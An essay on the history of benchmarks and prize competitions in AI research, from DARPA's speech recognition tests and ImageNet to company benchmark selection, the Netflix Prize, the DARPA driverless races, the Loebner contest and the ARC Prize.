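A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of hidden steps, which are roughly the successive sounds in a word. Each step can produce a range of acoustic measurements, some more probable than others. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings that people have transcribed. To transcribe a new sentence, it searches for the words most likely to have produced that sound. It has no rules about how the tongue and lips form a "t", and no information about what words mean.

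Koch and Peterson report that BBN's system won narrowly in 1987, which surprised everyone involved. That win might have been luck, but the following year the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively in a larger field.

People had good reasons to be surprised. Carnegie Mellon had built the best systems of the 1970s. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists who cared about theory used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering". Pierce had also argued persuasively that a machine would need something like a native speaker's understanding. BBN's program had no such understanding, though its task was much easier than recognizing the general speech Pierce had in mind. The difference was that computers were faster and there were more recordings to learn from.

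The first test was much looser than the framework described above. Pallett's paper shows that each laboratory could score its results with its own software, as long as it followed the general rules. The test used new recordings of sentences from a list of 2,200 that BBN had written. Both teams already had the list, and in some cases they had fitted their grammars to all of it.

The two teams may not even have been doing the same task. A laboratory could choose to be tested on speakers new to its program, or on speakers who had already recorded training sentences for it. BBN took the second option and asked for 600 training sentences from each speaker. The test was also small. In the set for unfamiliar speakers, ten people read ten sentences each, or 836 words in total, so a difference of one percentage point was about eight words. The organisers had planned to use 1,200 sentences but settled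 for 100 because processing was slow. When visitors tried the systems in person, the programs processed only three to five sentences in half an hour.

A narrow win under these conditions is weak evidence that statistics were better than rules. The later results deserve more weight because the testing improved. Pallett reported in 1989 that further rounds had taken place in October 1987 and June 1988, and that his group had by then written uniform scoring software. He names four participants in the early tests, BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI, a research institute in California. Koch and Peterson say that five more teams joined in the second year, so the two sources disagree about how many teams took part.

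Koch and Peterson stress that a crude measure settled an argument that years of debate had not. That seems a fair description of what happened, but the test was not entirely neutral between the two approaches. DARPA had paid for a large set of transcribed recordings and given it to everyone. Such data helps a program that learns from examples more than one with hand-written rules.

### What the funder gained

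The most obvious benefit of a score was protection against exaggeration. A manager who knew nothing about phonetics could now see which system made fewer mistakes, without having to judge whether the presenters seemed nervous. But the protection covered only what the test measured. Lippmann notes that engineers carefully tuned their recognisers for each collection of recordings, and that a recogniser developed for one collection generally did worse on another.

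Because the metric stayed the same, DARPA's managers could also plot the error rate from one test to the next and show their own superiors the progress. Liberman says that in projects of this type, error rates usually fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off. An error rate that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year reaches 18 per cent after one year and about 12 per cent after five. No single step looks like a breakthrough, but a steady decline is a good argument for another year's funding, and speech researchers had not had such an argument before.

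The third gain was control over what people worked on. In the 1970s, leading AI researchers had helped to set DARPA's agenda. Koch and Peterson say that under the new system the agency chose the problems, divided them into tasks that researchers could manage and measure, and invited companies to compete with universities for the grants. This lets a sponsor steer research quite precisely. American intelligence agencies mostly want translation into English, for example, while a company that sells software abroad needs translation from English, and whoever pays for the test decides which counts as progress.

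Researchers kept some say in the details. Pallett's paper records many meetings and drafts in which the laboratories commented on the rules. Carnegie Mellon asked for sentences that a person could read in less than six seconds, and the organisers dropped the longer ones from the live test. The laboratories and DARPA also agreed to shorten the main test. But DARPA had already chosen the task, which was to recognise naval queries, and the negotiations were about how to test it.

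Many researchers disliked DARPA's approach. Liberman summarises their complaint as "It's like being in first grade again", because it told them exactly what to do and then tested them over and over. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce thought the exercise was pointless because the goal was as impossible as turning water into gasoline.

The researchers' attitude changed once they had the scoring program on their own computers. They could change a system, run it on the practice data and soon see whether the error rate had gone down. This was the hill climbing that Minsky had described in 1961, with the researchers making the small changes. Liberman says that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Many groups came to find the shared data and the exchange of methods so useful that they took part in the tests without DARPA funding.

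## How did shared scoring become the norm, and what did it crowd out?

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has counted how many conference talks on language processing used published datasets and formal metrics. In 1983 he found none that used either, but at a conference in 2010, almost all of the 274 presentations used both.

DARPA's money explains only part of this change. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech researcher, describes a group at IBM that worked this way before DARPA did. Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group compared algorithms on fixed training and test data with automatic scoring. He also wanted to share the material with outsiders, partly because sharing expensive dictionaries and translated texts cut his costs. In 1989 IBM gave away its copy of the Canadian parliament's debates, with the English text matched to the French so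 that a program could learn to translate from it.

Other researchers still had trouble getting data. The Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 for this reason, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022). Meanwhile, DARPA extended its tests from speech to searching, summarising and translating text.

The practice then spread to researchers DARPA didn't fund. Koch and Peterson report that researchers at Bell Labs introduced MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 1993 as a benchmark for anyone working on vision. Conferences began to run competitions without DARPA or NIST, and companies later sponsored some of them. Eventually, because of reviewers' expectations, anyone who wanted to publish at a leading machine-learning conference more or less had to beat the best existing score, whoever funded their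 work.

### Why researchers kept doing it

Liberman gives a third reason why the method worked, besides the flow of money and the hourly self-testing. People who used the same data and metric formed a community because they could understand each other's results.

In the obituary, Liberman adds that shared tasks made the field easier to enter. A student who couldn't afford to record and transcribe speakers could use the published recordings and scoring program to start work on the same problem as IBM.

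He also recalls how different the old community had been. In the late 1970s he suggested that Kenneth Church, then a student at MIT, collect some transcribed speech and use it to attach probabilities to his grammar rules. Church answered with a saying of one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Within about a decade, Church was one of the leading advocates of statistical methods.

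Shared tests also let researchers accumulate improvements too small to notice otherwise. If an error rate of 40 per cent falls by a tenth of its value each year, it reaches about 14 per cent after ten years. The improvement is 4 percentage points in the first year but only about 1.5 in the tenth, or 15 words in a test of a thousand. Laboratories that each used their own recordings could not have told a gain that small from luck, so the next team would not have known which system to build on.

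Liberman wrote in 2010 that speech recognition and machine translation had become quite workable in this way, without any major breakthrough, and that many well-informed people had not expected it. Computers had also become much faster, so better scoring doesn't explain all of the progress. But faster computers alone would not have let researchers determine which of two similar methods was better.

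### Data, code and a leaderboard

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, puts more weight on what happened after 2010. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the speed of recent AI research to three practices that matured together. Researchers share their data, share code that lets others rerun the whole experiment, and take part in challenges, each with a public dataset, a fixed metric, a set of competitors and a leaderboard (a public table of the best scores).

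None of these practices was new, but they used to take a lot of work. Under DARPA's rules, a team had to explain its method to its rivals, who then had to build their own version from the explanation. Today a researcher can often fetch another team's data and program with a single line of code and run a modified version of the experiment minutes after hearing about it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

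To show that all three practices matter, Donoho looks at fields that lack one of them. Some scientists share data and code but have no challenge, so nothing focuses many people on improving the same score. In much clinical research, patients' records are private, so outsiders can read about an algorithm but can't run it on the same data. Donoho thinks progress in such fields is noticeably slower. He may be right, but medicine is also slow for other reasons, such as having to wait for patients' outcomes.

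Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher, also values open data, rerunnable code and competition. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he complains that many people around machine learning would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why these practices work so well.

### Why didn't people wear the tests out?

According to standard statistics textbooks, public benchmarks should have failed. If a thousand people each guess the results of the same 100 coin tosses, the best of them will probably get about 66 right by luck, and anyone who saw only that score might mistake it for skill. Similarly, if thousands of researchers keep adjusting their programs and checking them against one test set, some programs will do well because they happen to suit its examples. The textbook remedy is to withhold the test set and use it as little as possible, which is roughly what NIST did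 for DARPA.

Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay on the institute's website, he accepts nearly all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research and reward researchers for gaming them, and then asks why they worked anyway.

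His answer is that the ranking of the models is much more reliable than their scores. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Researchers found that the models that did best on CIFAR-10 were largely the ones that did best on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, and that the ImageNet ranking held up on many other datasets.

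Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web material that they made as different from ImageNet as they could in everything except size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Scores do not carry over as rankings do, even between similar datasets. A model that scores 90 per cent on one set of photographs might score 75 per cent on another and still outperform the same competing models.

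This helps explain why people disagree so much about benchmarks. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes a policy researcher who says that benchmark scores are almost useless for judging whether a system is fit for use, and a machine-learning researcher who replies that they have guided a decade of progress. Koyejo says that both are right, because they are talking about different uses of the score. Someone choosing between two methods needs to know only which is better. A hospital deciding whether to use a program at all needs to know how often it will be wrong, and the error rate, unlike the order of the methods, doesn't carry over from the benchmark.

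Claims of superhuman performance are closer to the hospital's problem. Hardt's evidence is about comparisons between models, and he accepts the critics' point that test scores can be particularly misleading in comparisons of machines with humans.

### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

The most famous result in the history of benchmarks came in 2012, in the annual ImageNet competition. ImageNet then had about 1.3 million images, each labeled with the objects in it. No university could have afforded to label that many in the ordinary way, so the creators used Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers there earned less than the minimum wage, which researchers have since said they regret. Some of the categories were very narrow. Hardt recalls companies competing to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer.

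AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Such a program learns by changing these strengths, called parameters, to reduce its errors on the training examples.

AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in structure to LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight and about 60 million. AlexNet's makers could train a network 6,000 times larger because they used graphics cards, chips developed for video games, which do many calculations at once.

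Most researchers had not expected neural networks to win. Neural networks were out of fashion in the early 2000s because they were slow and difficult to train, and nobody could guarantee that training would find the best solution. A rival method, the support vector machine, did well on tests and had attractive mathematical guarantees. Even in 2011, theorists could have made a good case against backing neural networks. But entries in the competition were judged only on their mistakes, so AlexNet's makers did not have to win that argument first.

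Benchmarks have helped unpopular methods, which is the best reply to the charge that they merely protect popular ones. In speech recognition they helped a statistical method against hand-written rules, and in 2012 they helped neural networks against methods that most researchers preferred.

Some of the losers' objections survived. In 2017 Recht and Ali Rahimi received an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for a paper from ten years earlier. In their speech, they compared deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to alchemy, because researchers could make it work without understanding why. LeCun was furious and replied that sticking to methods because one can prove theorems about them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. His comparison was a good one, but it applies equally well to researchers who work only on problems they can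 score.

### Did research become narrower?

Koch and Peterson argue that in making progress, AI research lost variety and became an "epistemic monoculture". They take the image from farming, where planting a single crop can give huge harvests but reduces variety. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives going back to the field's early decades, and analysed about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences and similar venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topics for terms belonging to five approaches to AI, and estimated how fast new papers on each approach were appearing and when the rate changed.

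The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet's win. The number on the other approaches stayed about level, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank.

Koch and Peterson begin their explanation with careers. When reviewers judge a paper mainly by whether it beats the best score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best system. Someone with a very different idea has to beat a method that many people have spent years tuning. A senior scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance because it was sure to bring some improvement, while nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

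Researchers also changed how they presented their results. Papers in the 1980s and 1990s often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of training examples. On such a graph, a program that learned well from a hundred examples looked impressive even if another overtook it at a hundred thousand. Later papers mostly replaced the graph with a table of final accuracies, which shows only that the first program scored lower. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2025) objects to such tables altogether, calling them irrelevant to knowledge and blaming them for harming the environment and worsening social inequalities.

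The change in the papers is real, but benchmarks alone can't have caused it. DARPA's tests began in 1987, and Koch and Peterson themselves describe the next 25 years as varied and productive. Decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines were each popular for a time, and researchers judged all of them on accuracy. Researchers also still cared about mathematical theory and about making do with little data, and no single method was far ahead. Then, around 2012, graphics cards and very large datasets became available, and neural networks could make better use of them than the other methods could. Google and Facebook, which had more data and computers than any university, then invested heavily.

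A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. The networks were also so hard to understand that reviewers had trouble judging them any other way and relied even more on benchmarks. This explanation fits the dates better than one that blames benchmarks alone.

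It is still hard to say how much of the narrowing was a loss. Researchers may have neglected good ideas because they scored badly at first, or dropped weaker methods because a better one had come along. A count of papers would look the same in either case. It also puts every kind of neural network under one heading, so it can't show how much they varied.

Donoho doubts that deep learning had to win. He says researchers have since shown that other designs, which were easier to explain and needed far less computing, could have produced the same jump in 2012. He suggests that the money and talent might have followed one of those designs if somebody had entered it. Matching a result is easier after seeing how someone else got it, so the later work doesn't prove that researchers could have built a rival at the time. But if Donoho is right, the result of one competition helped decide where a whole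 field invested for the next decade, which should worry supporters of competitions, including Donoho himself.

Researchers have also concentrated on a small number of datasets. In a 2021 study, which Koch (2023) summarised in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, Koch and colleagues counted how often machine-learning papers used each dataset, then added up the totals for the roughly 400 institutions that had made the datasets. They told AIhub in an interview that about 12 of those institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all use. They also found that researchers often borrowed datasets made for a different task, which may not represent the new task well.

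Some concentration on a few datasets is unavoidable, since nobody could compare two systems if every laboratory used its own data. But it gives whoever makes the popular datasets a large say in what the field works on. DARPA used to have that power, and Koch and Peterson say it has largely passed to companies and elite universities.

### The goals nobody tried

There are at least some papers on methods that lost on benchmarks, but it is much harder to find out which goals researchers never took up because they had no way to score them.

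Recht raised this problem in his reply to Donoho, one of 16 commentaries published with the article, according to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). He compared machine-learning research to a huge genetic algorithm, a procedure that makes many variations on a solution, keeps the best ones and varies them again. He wrote that such a field "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't".

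Recht's description suggests that the field's successes come partly from what it chose to attempt. A student who wanted to build a program that gives good policy advice would have had no leaderboard to compete on and a weak paper by the standards of many conferences. Recht knows the field well, but this is his observation, and nobody has a list of the abandoned projects. "Ignores" is also a little strong, because researchers did work on conversation, creativity and common sense, though they found it harder to show progress.

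*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to show what such a field might miss. It objects to letting one standard determine which work survives, but doesn't call benchmarking itself a mistake.

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose turns out to be useful for another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, used to be part of the jaw. The same thing happens to ideas. Bernhard Riemann worked out a new kind of geometry in 1854 with no physical use in mind, and sixty years later it became essential to general relativity. But an idea can find a second use only if somebody has preserved it. Lotfi and colleagues worry that a field which keeps only what scores well today will discard ideas it later needs.

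Neural networks are one example of what shared scoring crowded out. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines did better on benchmarks, so researchers turned to them. That was sensible at the time, but it drew attention away from the method that later became the foundation of the field.

Machine translation followed a similar path. Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until the mid-2010s, helped by years of tuning and by software built around them. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually showed neural translation was better, but they complain that a new approach gets little support until it can win at its first serious attempt.

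Their other main example is the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fake examples, such as pictures of faces, and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so each has to improve as the other does. Goodfellow's team did not claim that their pictures were better than those from existing methods, only that the approach had potential. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference. The paper became one of the most cited in machine learning.

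These examples are weaker than they first appear. The conference accepted the adversarial network paper when benchmarks already dominated the field, so its reviewers could evidently recognise a good idea without a winning score. A small group of researchers also kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable. More support might have brought the breakthrough sooner, but in 2000 ImageNet didn't exist and nobody had yet shown how much graphics cards could speed up training. Neural networks may not have been ready, as their benchmark scores indicated.

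On the other hand, any list like this can include only ideas that survived, because nobody would know to mention a promising approach that benchmarks had eliminated completely.

Lotfi and colleagues have a better argument for keeping different research communities alive. Attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others, came from work on translation. Other researchers built it into the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and DeepMind later adapted it for predicting protein structures. The funders of translation research weren't trying to help biologists. But machine translation had many shared tests of its own, so this example supports working on many kinds of problem and is weaker evidence about whether to score them.

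Lotfi and colleagues are more persuasive about what researchers should do next. Whether a program wins at Go doesn't depend on who is judging, but people have to discuss and agree on standards before they can judge whether a system is safe or its reasoning is understandable. A field used to ready-made scoring rules may settle for a poor one because it is convenient. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want long-term funding and places to publish work that can't yet be compared with anything else.

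### Many scores, fewer shared ones

DARPA's competitors all took tests that the agency and NIST had chosen, whereas companies that release AI models today mostly choose which results to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one announcement. Many companies did highlight a few of the same benchmarks, such as AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition.

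Each of these scores may be crisp, but the companies have not agreed beforehand on which tests count. A company that runs fifty tests can announce the ten that make its model look best, and a competitor can announce a different ten, leaving readers few ways to compare the two models. Baack and colleagues also found that companies described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about their product. They conclude that companies now use the scores more for marketing than for measurement.

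Even when two companies use the same test, the comparison is less dependable than it was for ImageNet. Hardt points out that developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled the test. One model may score higher because it had more practice on similar material. He proposes giving every model the same practice material just before the test, so that none has an advantage.

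Combining many tests into one ranking can also make the order of models unstable. In some popular rankings, adding a weak model can change the order of the strong ones at the top. Hardt compares this to an election in which a candidate with no chance of winning can still change who wins. The stable order that made ImageNet so useful is therefore no longer guaranteed.

Companies have 231 benchmarks to choose from, and to some extent they test a wider range of abilities than before, since models can now do far more than label photographs. But when Baack and colleagues looked at benchmarks presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning, they found mostly questions about science, engineering and especially mathematics.

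## What did prize competitions add?

Someone who offers a prize has to say beforehand what will win it, whereas a company announcing a new model can choose which scores to show. The losers also have every reason to look for flaws in the rule. A vague rule that would draw complaints from a few researchers in a benchmark could lead to a legal dispute when a million dollars depends on it. An organiser who cares about a broad, loosely defined problem therefore has to find a part of it, or a proxy for it, on which even the losers will accept the result.

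### A race across the desert

In its defence legislation for 2001, the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. DARPA responded by organising a race for driverless vehicles. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov inspired the agency.

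DARPA avoided a potentially long argument about what makes a good military vehicle by offering $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course in under ten hours without a driver. The rules still needed revision, and the *Public document archive* kept by Overbot, one of the entrants, lists three versions between February 14 and April 1, 2003. An early version of DARPA's *Rules* allowed no appeals of the agency's decisions. By 2005 the rules also banned animals from the vehicles, which prevented entrants from using them to steer.

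DARPA held its first race on March 13, 2004, over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about seven miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. A prize with a fixed standard can go unclaimed, unlike an annual benchmark contest, which always has a top entry, however poor.

DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on October 8, 2005. It closed the area around the 132-mile route to the teams ten weeks beforehand and told them the exact route only two hours before they started. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and that all but one went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds.

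Stanford's car won the prize by about 11 minutes. That margin is weak evidence that Stanford's approach was better, because luck can greatly affect a single run over one course. The race was much stronger evidence that the task was possible, which many people had doubted 19 months earlier.

### Turning traffic law into minutes

DARPA moved its third contest, held on November 3, 2007, to the streets of a disused air force base in California. Vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic law and sharing the roads with human drivers and each other. The first three would win $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

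Finishing time alone doesn't measure how well a car drove, so DARPA divided good driving in its Urban Challenge into items that an official could check. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists some of them, including stop lines, speed limits, following distance and whose turn it is at a junction. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged the driving with the California Driver Handbook in hand. *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, explains that the organisers then converted bad driving into time penalties, so the result was still measured in minutes.

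This was a less crisp metric than the desert race had used. Somebody had to decide how many minutes a bad turn was worth, and two officials watching the same junction might disagree about whether a car had pushed in. The penalties and separate starting times also meant that spectators couldn't tell who had won. DARPA's account from the time says that Stanford's new car, Junior, crossed the line first and that officials then worked through the night on the infractions and times. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won by about 19 minutes. (A later DARPA page says that Boss also crossed the line first, but Stanford Racing Team's log from race day agrees with the earlier account.)

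The organisers also decided what to leave out. Urmson and colleagues, who built Boss, note that the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. Leaving out pedestrians was understandable, but a car that has never been tested around them is far from useful in a city.

The rules also allowed more help than some teams expected. MIT's engineers expected little use from satellite positioning, which is unreliable among tall buildings and which an enemy can jam, so they built a car that navigated mainly by laser, radar and camera. But DARPA gave every team a map of the course before the race and let them look it over. In MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007), the leaders of the winning teams describe programming the coordinates of points along the course into their cars. MIT's car drove hesitantly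 and came fourth. MIT may have been working on the more important problem for a military convoy in a strange city, but its rivals had a better understanding of the contest.

### A tenth off the error

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, wanted to recommend films that its customers would enjoy. Enjoyment is hard to observe, but customers rated films from one to five stars. In October 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone whose program could predict those ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch.

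The metric was root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Suppose a program predicts 4 and 3 stars for two films. If the customer gives them 5 and 3, the errors are 1 and 0, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is √((1 + 0)/2), or about 0.71. If half stars were allowed and the customer gave 4.5 and 3.5, both errors would be half a star, and the RMSE would be √((0.25 + 0.25)/2) = 0.5.

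Squaring the errors makes one mistake of a full star count for more than two smaller mistakes that add up to one star. The organizers chose this formula, and a different one might have produced a different winner.

Under the rules in Netflix (2006), contestants received more than 100 million ratings from over 480,000 customers and had to predict 2.8 million more that Netflix withheld. The company secretly divided the withheld ratings at random into two parts. It published each team's score on one part and used the other to award the prize, so a team would gain nothing by tuning its program to the public scores. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9525 on the deciding part, and the target was 90 per cent of that, or 0.8572. Judges had to check that a winner's code could have produced its predictions, but they did not assess whether the method was elegant or useful.

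The rules also said that if two teams tied, the judges would consider the earlier submission first. After almost three years, two large alliances of former rivals finished with the same score to four decimal places. *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009) quotes the official result, an error of 0.8567, which was 10.06 per cent better than Cinematch. The Ensemble had the same error but lost because it submitted 20 minutes later, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009), or 24 minutes later, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009). The delay did not make its method worse, but both teams had agreed to the rule.

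### What Netflix did with the winner

Netflix never deployed the winning system. According to the company's own explanation, given in Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013), Netflix wanted better recommendations and chose RMSE as a "proxy question" because it was easier to evaluate. The company still got something valuable from the contest, most of it early on.

The team that led after the first year had worked more than 2,000 hours and combined 107 algorithms to improve on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent. Netflix's engineers looked at the two best algorithms. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers, learned from the ratings, and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other was a kind of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. A simple blend of the two had an error of about 0.88. The engineers put both into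 service after adapting them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to take account of new ratings as they arrived.

Those two algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the improvement that won the prize. The final system got the rest by blending hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the newer methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. The million-dollar prize depended on reducing the error from 0.88 to 0.8567, a difference of about a fortieth of a star, which would matter very little to somebody looking for a film.

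Amatriain adds that people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and that the 10 per cent target was fairly close to this limit. Contestants may have spent much of the last two years of the contest struggling with noise in the ratings they were trying to predict.

By the time the contest ended, Netflix customers who had ordered DVDs by post were beginning to stream films, and the company could see what they watched, when, and whether they gave up halfway. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, say that the company still used algorithms from the prize to predict ratings, but had found "much better ways" to help people choose. A customer might give five stars to a long documentary about a famine and still want a comedy on a Friday night, so predicting their ratings more accurately wouldn't help them choose what to watch that evening.

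Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, told Fortune that the company had got much more than its money's worth. He may well have been right, since a million dollars is cheap for two algorithms that stayed in use for years. The contest also helped other researchers. Lathia (2016), who worked on recommender systems, says that it made matrix factorisation the field's leading method, though he was struck by how little of the contestants' work reached Netflix's customers.

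### Leaving it to the judges

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, tried to run a prize without a mechanical score. He sponsored a contest based on the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to decide whether it is a person or a machine. Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could pass a demanding version of the test, and a smaller annual prize for the program the judges found most human.

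The first contest took place in Boston in November 1991. No program of the time could talk about everything, so the organisers limited each conversation to one topic. Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", a clever choice because a whimsical speaker doesn't have to make sense. Three judges mistook a human participant, an expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, one of them because they thought no person could know so much about the subject.

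Loebner's contest had a definite procedure for naming a winner, which was to add up the judges' rankings, but those rankings depended on who the judges were and what they thought people were like. The contest also rewarded entrants for evasive jokes and fake typing errors, which were far easier to program than understanding. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued that it encouraged trickery and that the money would be better spent on other kinds of prize. Marvin Minsky disliked it so much that in 1995 he offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop.

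The contest continued until 2019, and no one won the large prize. It got plenty of press coverage, but most AI researchers ignored it, and it had little influence on later conversational language models. This doesn't show that human judging can't work, because Loebner also had much less money than DARPA and set a goal that was decades out of reach. But DARPA's desert race also began with entrants that were nowhere near winning, and its teams could measure how many miles they had left. In Loebner's contest, a program that fooled two judges one year and three the next might not have improved, because the second panel could have been easier to fool.

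### Who came, and what they left behind

The driving and film contests attracted many people who had not worked on the problems before. For the 2005 driving race, 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, who gave up much of their own time. The rules barred teams from charging their costs to government contracts. DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the event, nearly four times the prize.

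Netflix's totals are less clear. Its press release gave more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries, while a company blog post reported in KDnuggets (2009) gave 44,014 entries from 5,169 teams. The larger team count may include teams that registered but never submitted an entry. Even 5,169 teams is a large number for a problem in applied statistics. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who helped design the contest, said in UC San Diego's *Netflix Turned to Computer Science Professor for Million Dollar Competition* (2009) that earlier data had been smaller and less difficult, and that having the Netflix data let researchers compare their methods.

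Some of the most useful results came from teams that lost. Team DAD's vehicle covered only 26 miles in 2005, but it carried a new rotating laser scanner with 64 sensors. Velodyne, the company behind the team, supplied the 64-beam scanners that both Boss and MIT's car used two years later. Oshkosh's truck finished outside the time limit, but the company adapted the truck's technology for an army supply vehicle. Boss's builders began work with Caterpillar on driverless mining trucks, and people from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later started the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo.

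DARPA told Congress that the prize had drawn thousands of inventors to an important area and that students were mentioning it in their graduate school applications. The agency had a reason to present the prize favorably, since its authority to award prizes was due to expire in 2007. But the evidence that the vehicles improved between 2004 and 2005 doesn't rest on DARPA's claims.

### A contest that excludes the strongest models

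The AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024. It shows how the same pressures affect work on a newer question, whether a program can learn something new from very few examples. The first two versions of Chollet's test for this consist of puzzles made of coloured squares. The program sees a few grids before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. An answer is correct only if every square is right, so scoring requires no judgement.

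To win the grand prize, a team has to score 85 per cent, publish its code, and run its program on limited hardware with no internet connection. These conditions keep the test puzzles secret and give small teams a chance. They also shut out the leading companies' models, which run on the companies' own computers. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on the first set of puzzles, but it used far more computing than the rules allowed, so it won nothing. The organisers moved to harder puzzles for 2025, when the best eligible entry scored about 24 per cent. For 2026 they added small games whose rules a program has to discover by playing. The prize table therefore ranks open programs that run on limited hardware and does not show which AI is best overall.

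### Important problems, or convenient ones?

Supporters of prizes can point to DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles. Congress had wanted such vehicles before anyone thought of a race, so ease of scoring wasn't why DARPA chose the problem. The prize attracted people whom an ordinary research grant would never have reached, and DARPA paid prize money only for success.

Sceptics argue that a prize draws people to whatever part of a problem makes a good contest. Netflix is the better example. The company cared about whether its customers found something to watch, but thousands of people spent three years improving predictions of star ratings in the second decimal place, partly because that was what the prize rewarded. Some of them would presumably have done more useful work on questions that had no million-dollar prize.

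Both views fit the evidence, because the organiser chooses both the problem and how to simplify it. DARPA and Netflix each started with a real need and narrowed it until they could name a winner. It mattered how much they left out and whether they later restored any of it. DARPA added traffic, junctions and parking once vehicles could handle the desert. Netflix kept its target fixed for three years, as the rules required, while its business changed. A fixed target makes a prize fair to contestants, but it also prevents the organiser from correcting a poor choice of metric partway through.

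## Why did DeepMind begin with games?

DeepMind started with a much vaguer aim than DARPA or Netflix. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, and Holloway's *DeepMind* gives its mission as "solving intelligence" and then using it to "solve everything else." That goal was too broad to test in a contest, and in its early years the company concentrated on games.

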